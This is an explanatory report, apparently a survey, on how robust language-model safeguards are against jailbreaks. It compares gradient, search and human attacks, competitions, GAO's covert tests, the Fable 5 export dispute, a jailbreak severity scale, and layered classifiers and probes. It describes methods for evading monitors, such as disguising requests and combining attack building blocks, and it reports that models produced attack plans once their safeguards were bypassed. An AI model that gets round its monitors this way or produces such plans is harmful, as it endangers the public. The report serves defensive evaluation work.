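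The Vicuna result shows that access to gradients does not guarantee a better attack. The Llama-2 result shows little, since the gap is only two requests out of 100. GCG's success rate there also conflicts with the 84% that Zou and colleagues measured on a model of the same name. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on many requests and used a keyword judge. Chao and colleagues optimized a suffix for each request, kept the model's default system prompt and used a judge that misses nearly half of real successes. GCG's true success rate on Llama-2 could lie anywhere between the two figures.

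Nguyen and colleagues also ran both attacks, and which one succeeded more often depended on the judge. PAIR had the higher success rate with keyword matching (91.3% to 66.0%) and with the classifier (46.0% to 21.3%), but GCG had the higher rate with the rubric (26.7% to 20.7%). PAIR had only nine target calls per request in this test, and GCG ran for 250 steps. GCG's lead under the rubric is nine successes out of 150 cases, so it could be sampling error. Across the two studies, GCG has no large, consistent advantage over PAIR on these small models, although PAIR uses far fewer queries.

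Chao and colleagues also tested how well prompts found on an open model transfer to closed ones. GCG suffixes from Vicuna worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. PAIR prompts from Vicuna worked 27% of the time on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro. Running PAIR directly on the closed models raised those rates to 48% on GPT-4 and 73% on Gemini Pro. Souly and colleagues likewise found GCG suffixes effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and suggest that developers may have trained newer models against them.

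These transfer results are weak evidence about how well an attack would work with stolen weights. A suffix that fails on GPT-4 after the attacker optimized it on Vicuna might have succeeded if the attacker had computed the gradients on GPT-4 itself.

### Four kinds of adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, using attackers who adapted to each one. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of them.

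The study used four kinds of attack, all of which propose a prompt, score the result, select the most promising attempts and try again:

- Gradient attacks used GCG.
- Reinforcement learning updated the attacker model's own weights to reward successful prompts. For each request, it ran 32 sessions of five attempts.
- Search asked a strong language model to revise earlier attempts, guided by the target's replies and scores from another model.
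- Human red-teaming was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The gradient attack was tested against only one defence, a protective prompt that its designers had optimized to block jailbreaks. On HarmBench requests, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning attack's score included the probability the model assigned to a harmful reply, which requires access to log probabilities. Nasr and colleagues treat such access as a separate category between full access and text alone, so the similar rates don't show that text-only attacks match white-box ones. Both rates are also so close to 100% that the test could not have shown a large advantage for either method.

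Reinforcement learning also succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breaking, while best-of-N succeeded on 52% in the test by Hughes and colleagues. The budgets and judges differed, but the gap shows that a defence's resistance to one black-box method is weak evidence that it will resist a stronger one.

The comparison between automated search and humans comes from prompt injection, so its percentages are not jailbreak rates. On 29 shared scenarios, search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each, while at least one person succeeded on every scenario. Hundreds of people had tried many of the scenarios, whereas search had one run on each and might have improved with several. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below search. Skilled people could therefore still beat this automated attack in 2025, but much of the humans'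 perfect collective score came from the number of people trying.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best for each defence, so the study does not rank all four methods on a common target. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable because text consists of separate tokens, and a gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping one for another. They generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. They checked every success by hand after finding that automated attackers exploited the scoring. In one case, the attacker raised its score by repeating text many times.

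### Why the targets have open weights

Outside researchers can run gradient attacks only on models with published weights, so Chao and colleagues reported no GCG results for their five closed targets. Developers of closed models could run both gradient and black-box attacks on their own systems, but the comparisons above include no such test.

The open models in the direct comparisons are also poor substitutes for the closed models of 2026. Vicuna has weak safeguards, so black-box attacks already succeed on most requests and gradient-based attacks have little room to do better. Llama-2 resisted both attacks in the test by Chao and colleagues, so its results are weak evidence of which attack is better. The most useful target would be a strong model on which black-box attacks succeed about half the time. GPT-5 fits that description, since TAP has a 50% success rate on it after 20 calls, but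 only OpenAI can compute its gradients.

A weak result for GCG also doesn't put an upper limit on what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief can remove the refusals from a private copy without searching for prompts. A suffix that works perfectly on that copy could still fail against a separate monitor on the deployed system, since the thief may not have the monitor's weights.

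## Human red-teaming by experts, competitors and auditors

Studies of human red-teaming rarely report ASR@B because researchers can't rerun a person's attack with the same requests, judge and number of target calls, as they can with an automated attack. People learn from each attempt, reuse tricks across requests and eventually give up. Depending on who attacks, the studies instead report the hours an expert needed, the share of messages in a public competition that broke a model, or only whether an auditor succeeded.

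### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so its success rate doesn't distinguish strong systems from weak ones. It instead records how long its expert red-teamers took to reach that level of success, whereas ASR@B measures the success rate for a fixed amount of effort.

The institute's main example compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time to jailbreak, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The later one took more than 7 hours, and the experts had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, although the second took roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

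Success in these two tests meant that the model complied at a high rate with requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The institute notes that compliance does not show that the answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. It uses a stricter threshold in its other comparisons, where the jailbroken model must be nearly as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The fortyfold ratio compares only one time for each system, and how long a search takes depends heavily on luck. If an expert had the same small chance of success in every minute, two equally robust systems would show a gap this large in favour of the later one about 2% of the time. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to more than 1,000. The kind of attack is better evidence of improvement, since a public technique was enough for the earlier system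 but the later one required a new technique. The institute does not name the systems or their developers, so the comparison may not reflect any single company's progress.

An attacker needs to develop a universal jailbreak only once. If that takes seven hours and the jailbreak is used for 100 requests, the average is about four minutes per request. The average falls with each further use until the developer finds the jailbreak and blocks it.

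### Why attack times differ

Attack times varied widely, even among systems released at about the same time. Basic jailbreaks publicly available online worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute attributes most of this variation to how much effort each developer put into building and testing its defences, and to which systems it chose to protect with its most advanced safeguards.

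Models are also much better defended against biological misuse than against most other kinds. A developer may build a monitor for only one category, which leaves the others easier to jailbreak. Some categories also have few legitimate uses, so a developer can block them broadly without inconveniencing many customers. Coverage was uneven even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

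Experts also broke models with public weights much faster than well-defended closed models, and developers cannot patch copies they do not host. But closed models were about as quick to break when their developers were less careful or the type of request was less protected. Stealing the weights could therefore save an expert many hours on the best-defended topics but almost no time on others. Interfaces that let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or that leave out some safeguards, can also introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix.

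All these times come from models released before November 2025. Safeguards in the biological domain were changing quickly then, so the times may be a poor guide to closed models in late 2026.

### Capability and robustness in human attacks

The institute also checked whether more capable models are harder to break. It measured capability with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and robustness with attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The two were almost unrelated, with GPQA scores accounting for less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097).

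Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable targets were usually harder to jailbreak. Both results can be right, because the targets in the Panfilov study ranged from small, old open models to leading closed ones, whereas the institute studies models near the frontier, and a correlation usually weakens when the models in the sample are similar. The competition also used human attackers and centred on AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks.

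Upgrading a model without upgrading its monitor may make the system easier to break. If the model understands a language or encoding that the monitor does not, an attacker can converse with the model in that form and the monitor will miss it.

### How Gray Swan's competitions work

Gray Swan has run 19 public challenges since September 2024. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and won more than $1 million in prizes. Participants attack the models without knowing their names, which keeps a developer's reputation from influencing which models they target.

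The rules vary between challenges. At one linked to the 2025 DEF CON hacker conference, Gray Swan scored submissions automatically, and participants could appeal to human judges after the contest closed. The model had to produce most of the harmful content itself, so participants could not score by pasting in the answer. Each person could register only one account and had to keep successful jailbreaks secret for at least 30 days after the contest.

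Another challenge, with eight anonymized models, used a stricter standard. Gray Swan explains that a submission counted only if it succeeded in all of several test cases for the same behaviour, which ruled out attacks that had worked once by luck. Participants could also see the models' system prompts and reasoning, the judges' criteria and feedback on their scores. Ordinary users see little of this, so the results apply to better-informed attackers.

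Prizes influence what participants try in red-teaming competitions. The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran the 2025 agent challenge with a prize pool of $171,800, and 161 of several thousand participants won money. Gray Swan rewarded participants for the number of breaks they found, for being the first to make a particular model show a particular behaviour, and for their own first break. Prizes for volume encourage participants to reuse one good technique as often as possible, and prizes for being first draw skilled people towards models that nobody has broken yet.

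Competitions are useful mainly because participants adapt their attacks. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* argues that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security, since their requests are known in advance and their attacks do not respond to the defence. The speaker represents Gray Swan, which has an interest in that conclusion. But NIST gives a similar reason for working with competition data, which is that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to each target.

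*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by the data company Scale AI, in which experienced red-teamers held conversations with models protected by published defences. The red-teamers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while reported success rates for automated single-turn attacks against the same defences were below 10%. Because the comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns, it does not show how much of the gap came from human skill.

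### The November 2026 challenge

The most recent challenge ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and ranked 24 models by the share of attempts that broke them. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. Nvidia usually publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, so the 11.4% figure may not be for a closed model.

Directly below this result, Gray Swan lists totals without naming the competition they belong to:

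| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Participants | 4,508 |
| Participants with at least one break | 1,179 |
| Attempts (user messages) | 5.7 million |
| Breaks | 157,308 |
| Breaks per attempt | 2.8% |
| Models tested | 26 |

The figures of 26 models and 5.7 million messages almost certainly describe one challenge, since the 19 challenges together covered 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. Each conversation needs at least one user message, so 5.7 million messages cannot be the total. The figures most likely describe the November challenge, because of where they appear and because that challenge ranked 24 models, which is close to 26. Two more models may have taken part without being ranked.

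### Low rates and large numbers of breaks

People sent 5.7 million messages, so a break rate of 2.8% produced 157,308 breaks. If they had spread the messages evenly over 26 models, each would have received about 219,000, and even the most resistant model, with a break rate of 0.3%, would have had about 660 breaks.

For a single attacker, the difference between 0.3% and 11.4% is still large. If each message succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 230 messages for a 50% chance of breaking the most resistant model and about six for the least resistant.

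The chance of success varied between messages, though. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages. If each had a 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent that many would have succeeded, yet 74% of participants never broke a model. Many of them probably sent only a few messages, and skill must have varied too. The 1,179 people who did succeed averaged 133 breaks each. A company that wants to know what a determined attacker can do should therefore look at the most successful participants, because an average over all messages doesn't show how often they succeeded.

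The number of breaks can also exceed the number of different jailbreaks, because one technique that works on several models and behaviours can produce dozens of breaks. Blocking that technique might eliminate a large share of the total, while 100 unrelated techniques would be much harder to block.

The break rate depends heavily on what the organiser counts as an attempt. In the eight-model challenge, participants made 64,844 submissions, of which 4,389 succeeded, and the models produced 606,345 replies.

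| Challenge | Unit | Number of attempts | Breaks | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | Submission | 64,844 | 4,389 | 6.8% |
| Eight models | Model reply | 606,345 | 4,389 | 0.7% |
| Probably November 2026 | User message | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

The 4,389 successes amount to 6.8% of submissions but 0.7% of replies, because participants received more than nine replies, on average, for each submission. The November figures count a message that only sets up later ones as a failed attempt, even if the attack needed it to succeed. An attack that always works but takes ten messages would therefore have a break rate of 10%. For this reason, the November rates cannot be compared with the ASRs of TAP or best-of-N, or with Gray Swan's own fixed tests of resistance to chemical and biological misuse.

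Comparisons between models in the same challenge are safer because the rules and judges are the same. Each model also receives so many messages that sampling error hardly matters. But participants choose which models to attack, and if the most skilled concentrate on the hardest models, the gap between those models and the rest will look smaller than it is.

One Gray Swan competition, which the company reported on in March 2026, tested indirect prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke every model at least once.

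### Covert tests by a government auditor

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack. GAO told nobody in advance, whereas developers know when the UK AI Security Institute or Gray Swan is testing their models. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released to the public on November 18, 2026, describes the results.

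GAO consulted experts and then chose two scenarios, an attack with an explosive device and one on the electrical grid. It picked the four platforms by usage in April 2026 and randomly assigned each to a scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO labels the platforms A to D in its results table, so readers can't rank the companies.

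All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques. Its staff then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. This is a much more demanding test than a judge model's score because it measures whether the answer would work in practice.

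GAO stresses that none of the information was new, but says the platforms assembled it into workable plans within hours, work that would have taken a person weeks or months. The harm comes from the time saved, which attack success rates do not measure.

Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate, even though all four succeeded. If such attempts worked 60% of the time, four out of four would still succeed about 13% of the time. Each platform faced only one scenario, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The tests show that the safeguards of spring 2026 did not reliably stop a persistent user on these subjects, even when those safeguards had detected a problem.

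GAO overcame account suspensions, among other obstacles, whereas many estimates of an attacker's costs assume that a suspension ends the attack. Company officials told GAO in general terms that they would keep improving the safety of their platforms.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

GAO planned its tests as an audit. The jailbreak with the greatest political consequences in 2026 came from another company, and the people involved disagreed about whether it was serious.

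Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 in the second week of June. Within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have raised the matter with US officials.

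On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* notes that the ban also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

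An Anthropic source says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that company officials told the administration the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could achieve the same result and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not an entirely independent reviewer. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted.

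Much of the disagreement is about what the safeguards were supposed to block. Finding vulnerabilities is a routine part of defending software, so a model that refused all such work would be of little use to defenders. Anthropic says, in a description of its filters published after the dispute, that it tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It considers finding other vulnerabilities low-risk, although its filters still block many such requests as a safety margin. By that standard, a technique that only got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other models could also find would not have exposed a serious failure.

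Exploit code is harder to dismiss because the same description lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse, with no exception for exploits that other models could write. If Amazon's technique produced working exploits, it got past a safeguard by Anthropic's own later standard, even if attackers gained little from it. That would not show whether the export controls were proportionate.

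The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter trained to block the technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, reviewed the safeguards first. The filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. A filter for one technique is not evidence that other techniques will fail, and no one has published a success rate for Amazon's technique before or after the change.

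Fortune (2026) reports that, to avoid another such dispute, Anthropic also committed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by the capabilities an attacker gains, its scope and how easily someone can deploy it (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum based the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

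These criteria closely match those of a draft that Anthropic published in July for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks. The draft shows how such a scale can work in detail. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
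|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that existing tools do not already provide | Output at the level of a domain expert, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | The user needs great skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
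| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or easy to find |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. For any other jailbreak, the scorer adds the four scores and converts the sum to a level. The scorer can then raise this level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a combination with other known jailbreaks.

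Capability gain concerns knowledge of cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain is lower if only a few of the jailbreak's many answers are right, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw that month, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak, producing the same model behaviour, would now rate CJS-0 because attackers can find Log4Shell with any scanner.

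Applying the scale to Fable 5 narrows the dispute to a testable question about the size of the capability gain. Anthropic's statement that other models could do the same implies that the gain was close to zero, which someone could check by giving those models the same tasks. The government's response makes more sense if the gain was large, or if officials feared that the technique would extend to harder tasks.

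The UK institute's hours can also be scored on this scale, as one part of a wider assessment. A jailbreak that an expert finds in 10 minutes from public sources would score the maximum for discoverability. One that takes 7 hours of original work would score lower, but still well above the minimum, which the draft reserves for jailbreaks that require months of work or a secret technique. A universal jailbreak would score high for breadth. An ordinary ASR does not directly measure any of the four axes.

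Measuring gain against existing tools has a drawback. If two companies release models with the same dangerous capability and both are easy to jailbreak, each company could point to the other's model and argue that jailbreaking its own model adds nothing, even though the two models together have made attacks easier. To avoid this, the draft would need a baseline that excludes other jailbroken models.

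Because discoverability affects the score, a secret technique scores low, which gives a developer less reason to hurry, but the score jumps as soon as someone publishes the technique. A finder whom a developer ignores could therefore raise a jailbreak's official severity by making it public, which would also help attackers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* suggests that the designers learn from two decades of scoring software flaws, which also required distinguishing how bad a flaw is from how likely anyone is to exploit it.

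Even with a common scale, it is unsettled who assigns the score. Adam Gleave, who leads the safety organisation FAR.AI, and his co-authors write that developers listen to outside findings but contest their severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and do not guarantee any action. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, including bounty programmes. Someone who finds and scores a jailbreak in another company's model may have nowhere to report it.

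## How layered safeguards change the success rates

The best-defended closed models combine refusal training with several monitors. An attack has to get past all of them in the same exchange and still produce a useful answer. Success rates against these systems are low, and in some tests nobody finds a universal jailbreak, so researchers need a way to estimate how strong an unbroken defence is.

### Several checks in one exchange

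For a system with one monitor on inputs and another on outputs, the chance that an attempt succeeds is a product:

P(success) = P(input passes) × P(model complies) × P(output passes) × P(answer is useful)

Each factor after the first assumes that the attempt got that far. If every factor were 50%, about 6% of attempts would succeed.

Disguising a request or its reply helps a jailbreak get past a monitor, which can easily recognize plain wording, but it also tends to make the answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that scattered the request through a longer text and disguised the reply. On a subset of the GPQA science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing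 and the second removed about half. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less when jailbroken, so developers can't count on this loss to last.

Extra monitors also help less if they tend to miss the same attacks. Two monitors that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if their errors overlap completely.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

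The best-documented monitors are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, language models fine-tuned to score text as harmful or harmless. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate example requests and replies for each kind. Anthropic then varied the examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak styles, and trained two classifiers on them. The input classifier scores the prompt, and the output classifier updates its score after every token of the reply and stops the reply if the score crosses a threshold.

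Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer of a prototype added, using a random tenth of the prompts people had sent to attack it. They counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained at least half as much relevant detail as replies from a model without safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
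| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attempts that got past refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. Even without safeguards, only 16% of the prompts produced a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. These rates are per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying could break a much larger share of requests.

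The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude app, so the company could not have released it. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less compute, and tested it on jailbreak techniques held out of its training. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and under 5% of the time with them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an online summary, gives the success rate with the classifiers as 4.4%.

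The researchers discarded prompts that could not get a harmful answer even from a model without safeguards, which raised the 86% figure. They also set the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may have lowered the 4.4% figure. The attacks did not adapt to the system's replies, although some were designed to get around classifiers.

The new version refused about 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A version that covered the prototype's wider range of topics refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the refusal rate depends on how much a developer tries to block as well as on the quality of the classifiers.

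### What the first bounties found

Anthropic also paid people to attack the prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to find one method that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards gave, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as that model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

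Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants asked milder questions whose answers overlapped with the rubric, and others got replies that scored points by being very long. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Testing a classifier on its own would not have revealed this error.

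Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is much less useful for a task with many steps. If an attacker needs detailed answers for ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. This calculation exaggerates the protection, since real attackers can retry a step or look up the answer elsewhere. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they would work on nearly every step.

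In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

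The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to use it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally patch a weakness or investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers. The 3,700 hours are all participants' time combined, so they don't measure how long the successful jailbreak took to find.

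### The second generation

In the first design, one classifier saw only the prompt and the other saw only the reply, so attackers could make each look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, and then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed.

Their final system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activations into a score:

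P(harmful) = σ(W · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at a given token, W and b are numbers set during training, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, a separate language model. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

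The probe also reduces shared blind spots. On past jailbreak attempts, its scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier worked much better than using either alone. However, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the probe passes to it, so the two stages are not independent barriers.

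Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs, again with eight target questions on weapons. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. The last three columns show the number of attacks that got answers to all eight, the share of production traffic refused, and the compute used relative to the older design.

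| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | All eight answered | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

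The final design had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. If it were no stronger than the oldest design, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large from the oldest design would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. There is therefore better evidence that the new approach is stronger than that any one version of it is. The designs also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

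The final design's compute savings are much clearer. It uses about one-thirtieth as much compute as the older design, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Most of the drop in refusals did not require the new design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of traffic with the first system to 0.05%, but the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues retested it with new thresholds.

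A universal jailbreak can exist even if a bounty programme fails to find one. No participant found one for the version with two external classifiers, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. So far, an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final design have revealed only one high-risk vulnerability, which one participant found in 30 hours.

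### OpenAI's layers and bounties

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement but has published less about how well each part works. It describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later analysis of usage to detect and disrupt misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of cyber misuse. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

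OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A success rate measured from a new account may therefore overstate the success of an attacker whose account already has a record of suspicious requests. For ordinary use, OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

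Outsiders usually see only whether the whole system let an answer through, so they can't tell which layer stopped a failed attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI let the institute's staff switch off individual protections and read the reasoning of the company's monitors. This helped them find weaknesses that another layer might have hidden.

OpenAI's bounties provide little evidence about success rates. Its public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, while a private programme covers universal jailbreaks for biological misuse. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the announcement gives no results from the programme's earlier version. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude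 3.7 Sonnet. The oldest design in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison guarded the same model, so some of its 13 vulnerabilities may have been found through that bounty.

The reward a developer will pay for a jailbreak may be far above or below the cost of finding one. Estimating that cost requires a controlled search.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran such a search for FAR.AI. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 can carry the harmful request, 21 add something around it, 17 change its form and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by one experienced red-teamer.

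The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, each combination went through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. It had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain.

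A reply counted as a success only if GPT-5.4 mini judged that it complied with the request, stayed relevant to it and contained at least half of the harmful details in a rubric. GPT-5.4 mini did not check whether those details were correct.

The table gives the number of combinations that were universal in at least one domain. The average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

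| Target model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Expert-guided (500 tried) | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On the two weaker models, the expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones. The share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both sets of combinations did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The two older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

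The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. People who checked 600 replies found that the automated judges had counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If the judges missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The true miss rate for strong jailbreaks is probably lower, because the sample from the two weaker models was chosen to include equal numbers of replies that the judges had accepted and rejected.

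Requests sent without a jailbreak would not have revealed these differences. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without one. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

### Which layer stopped the attacks?

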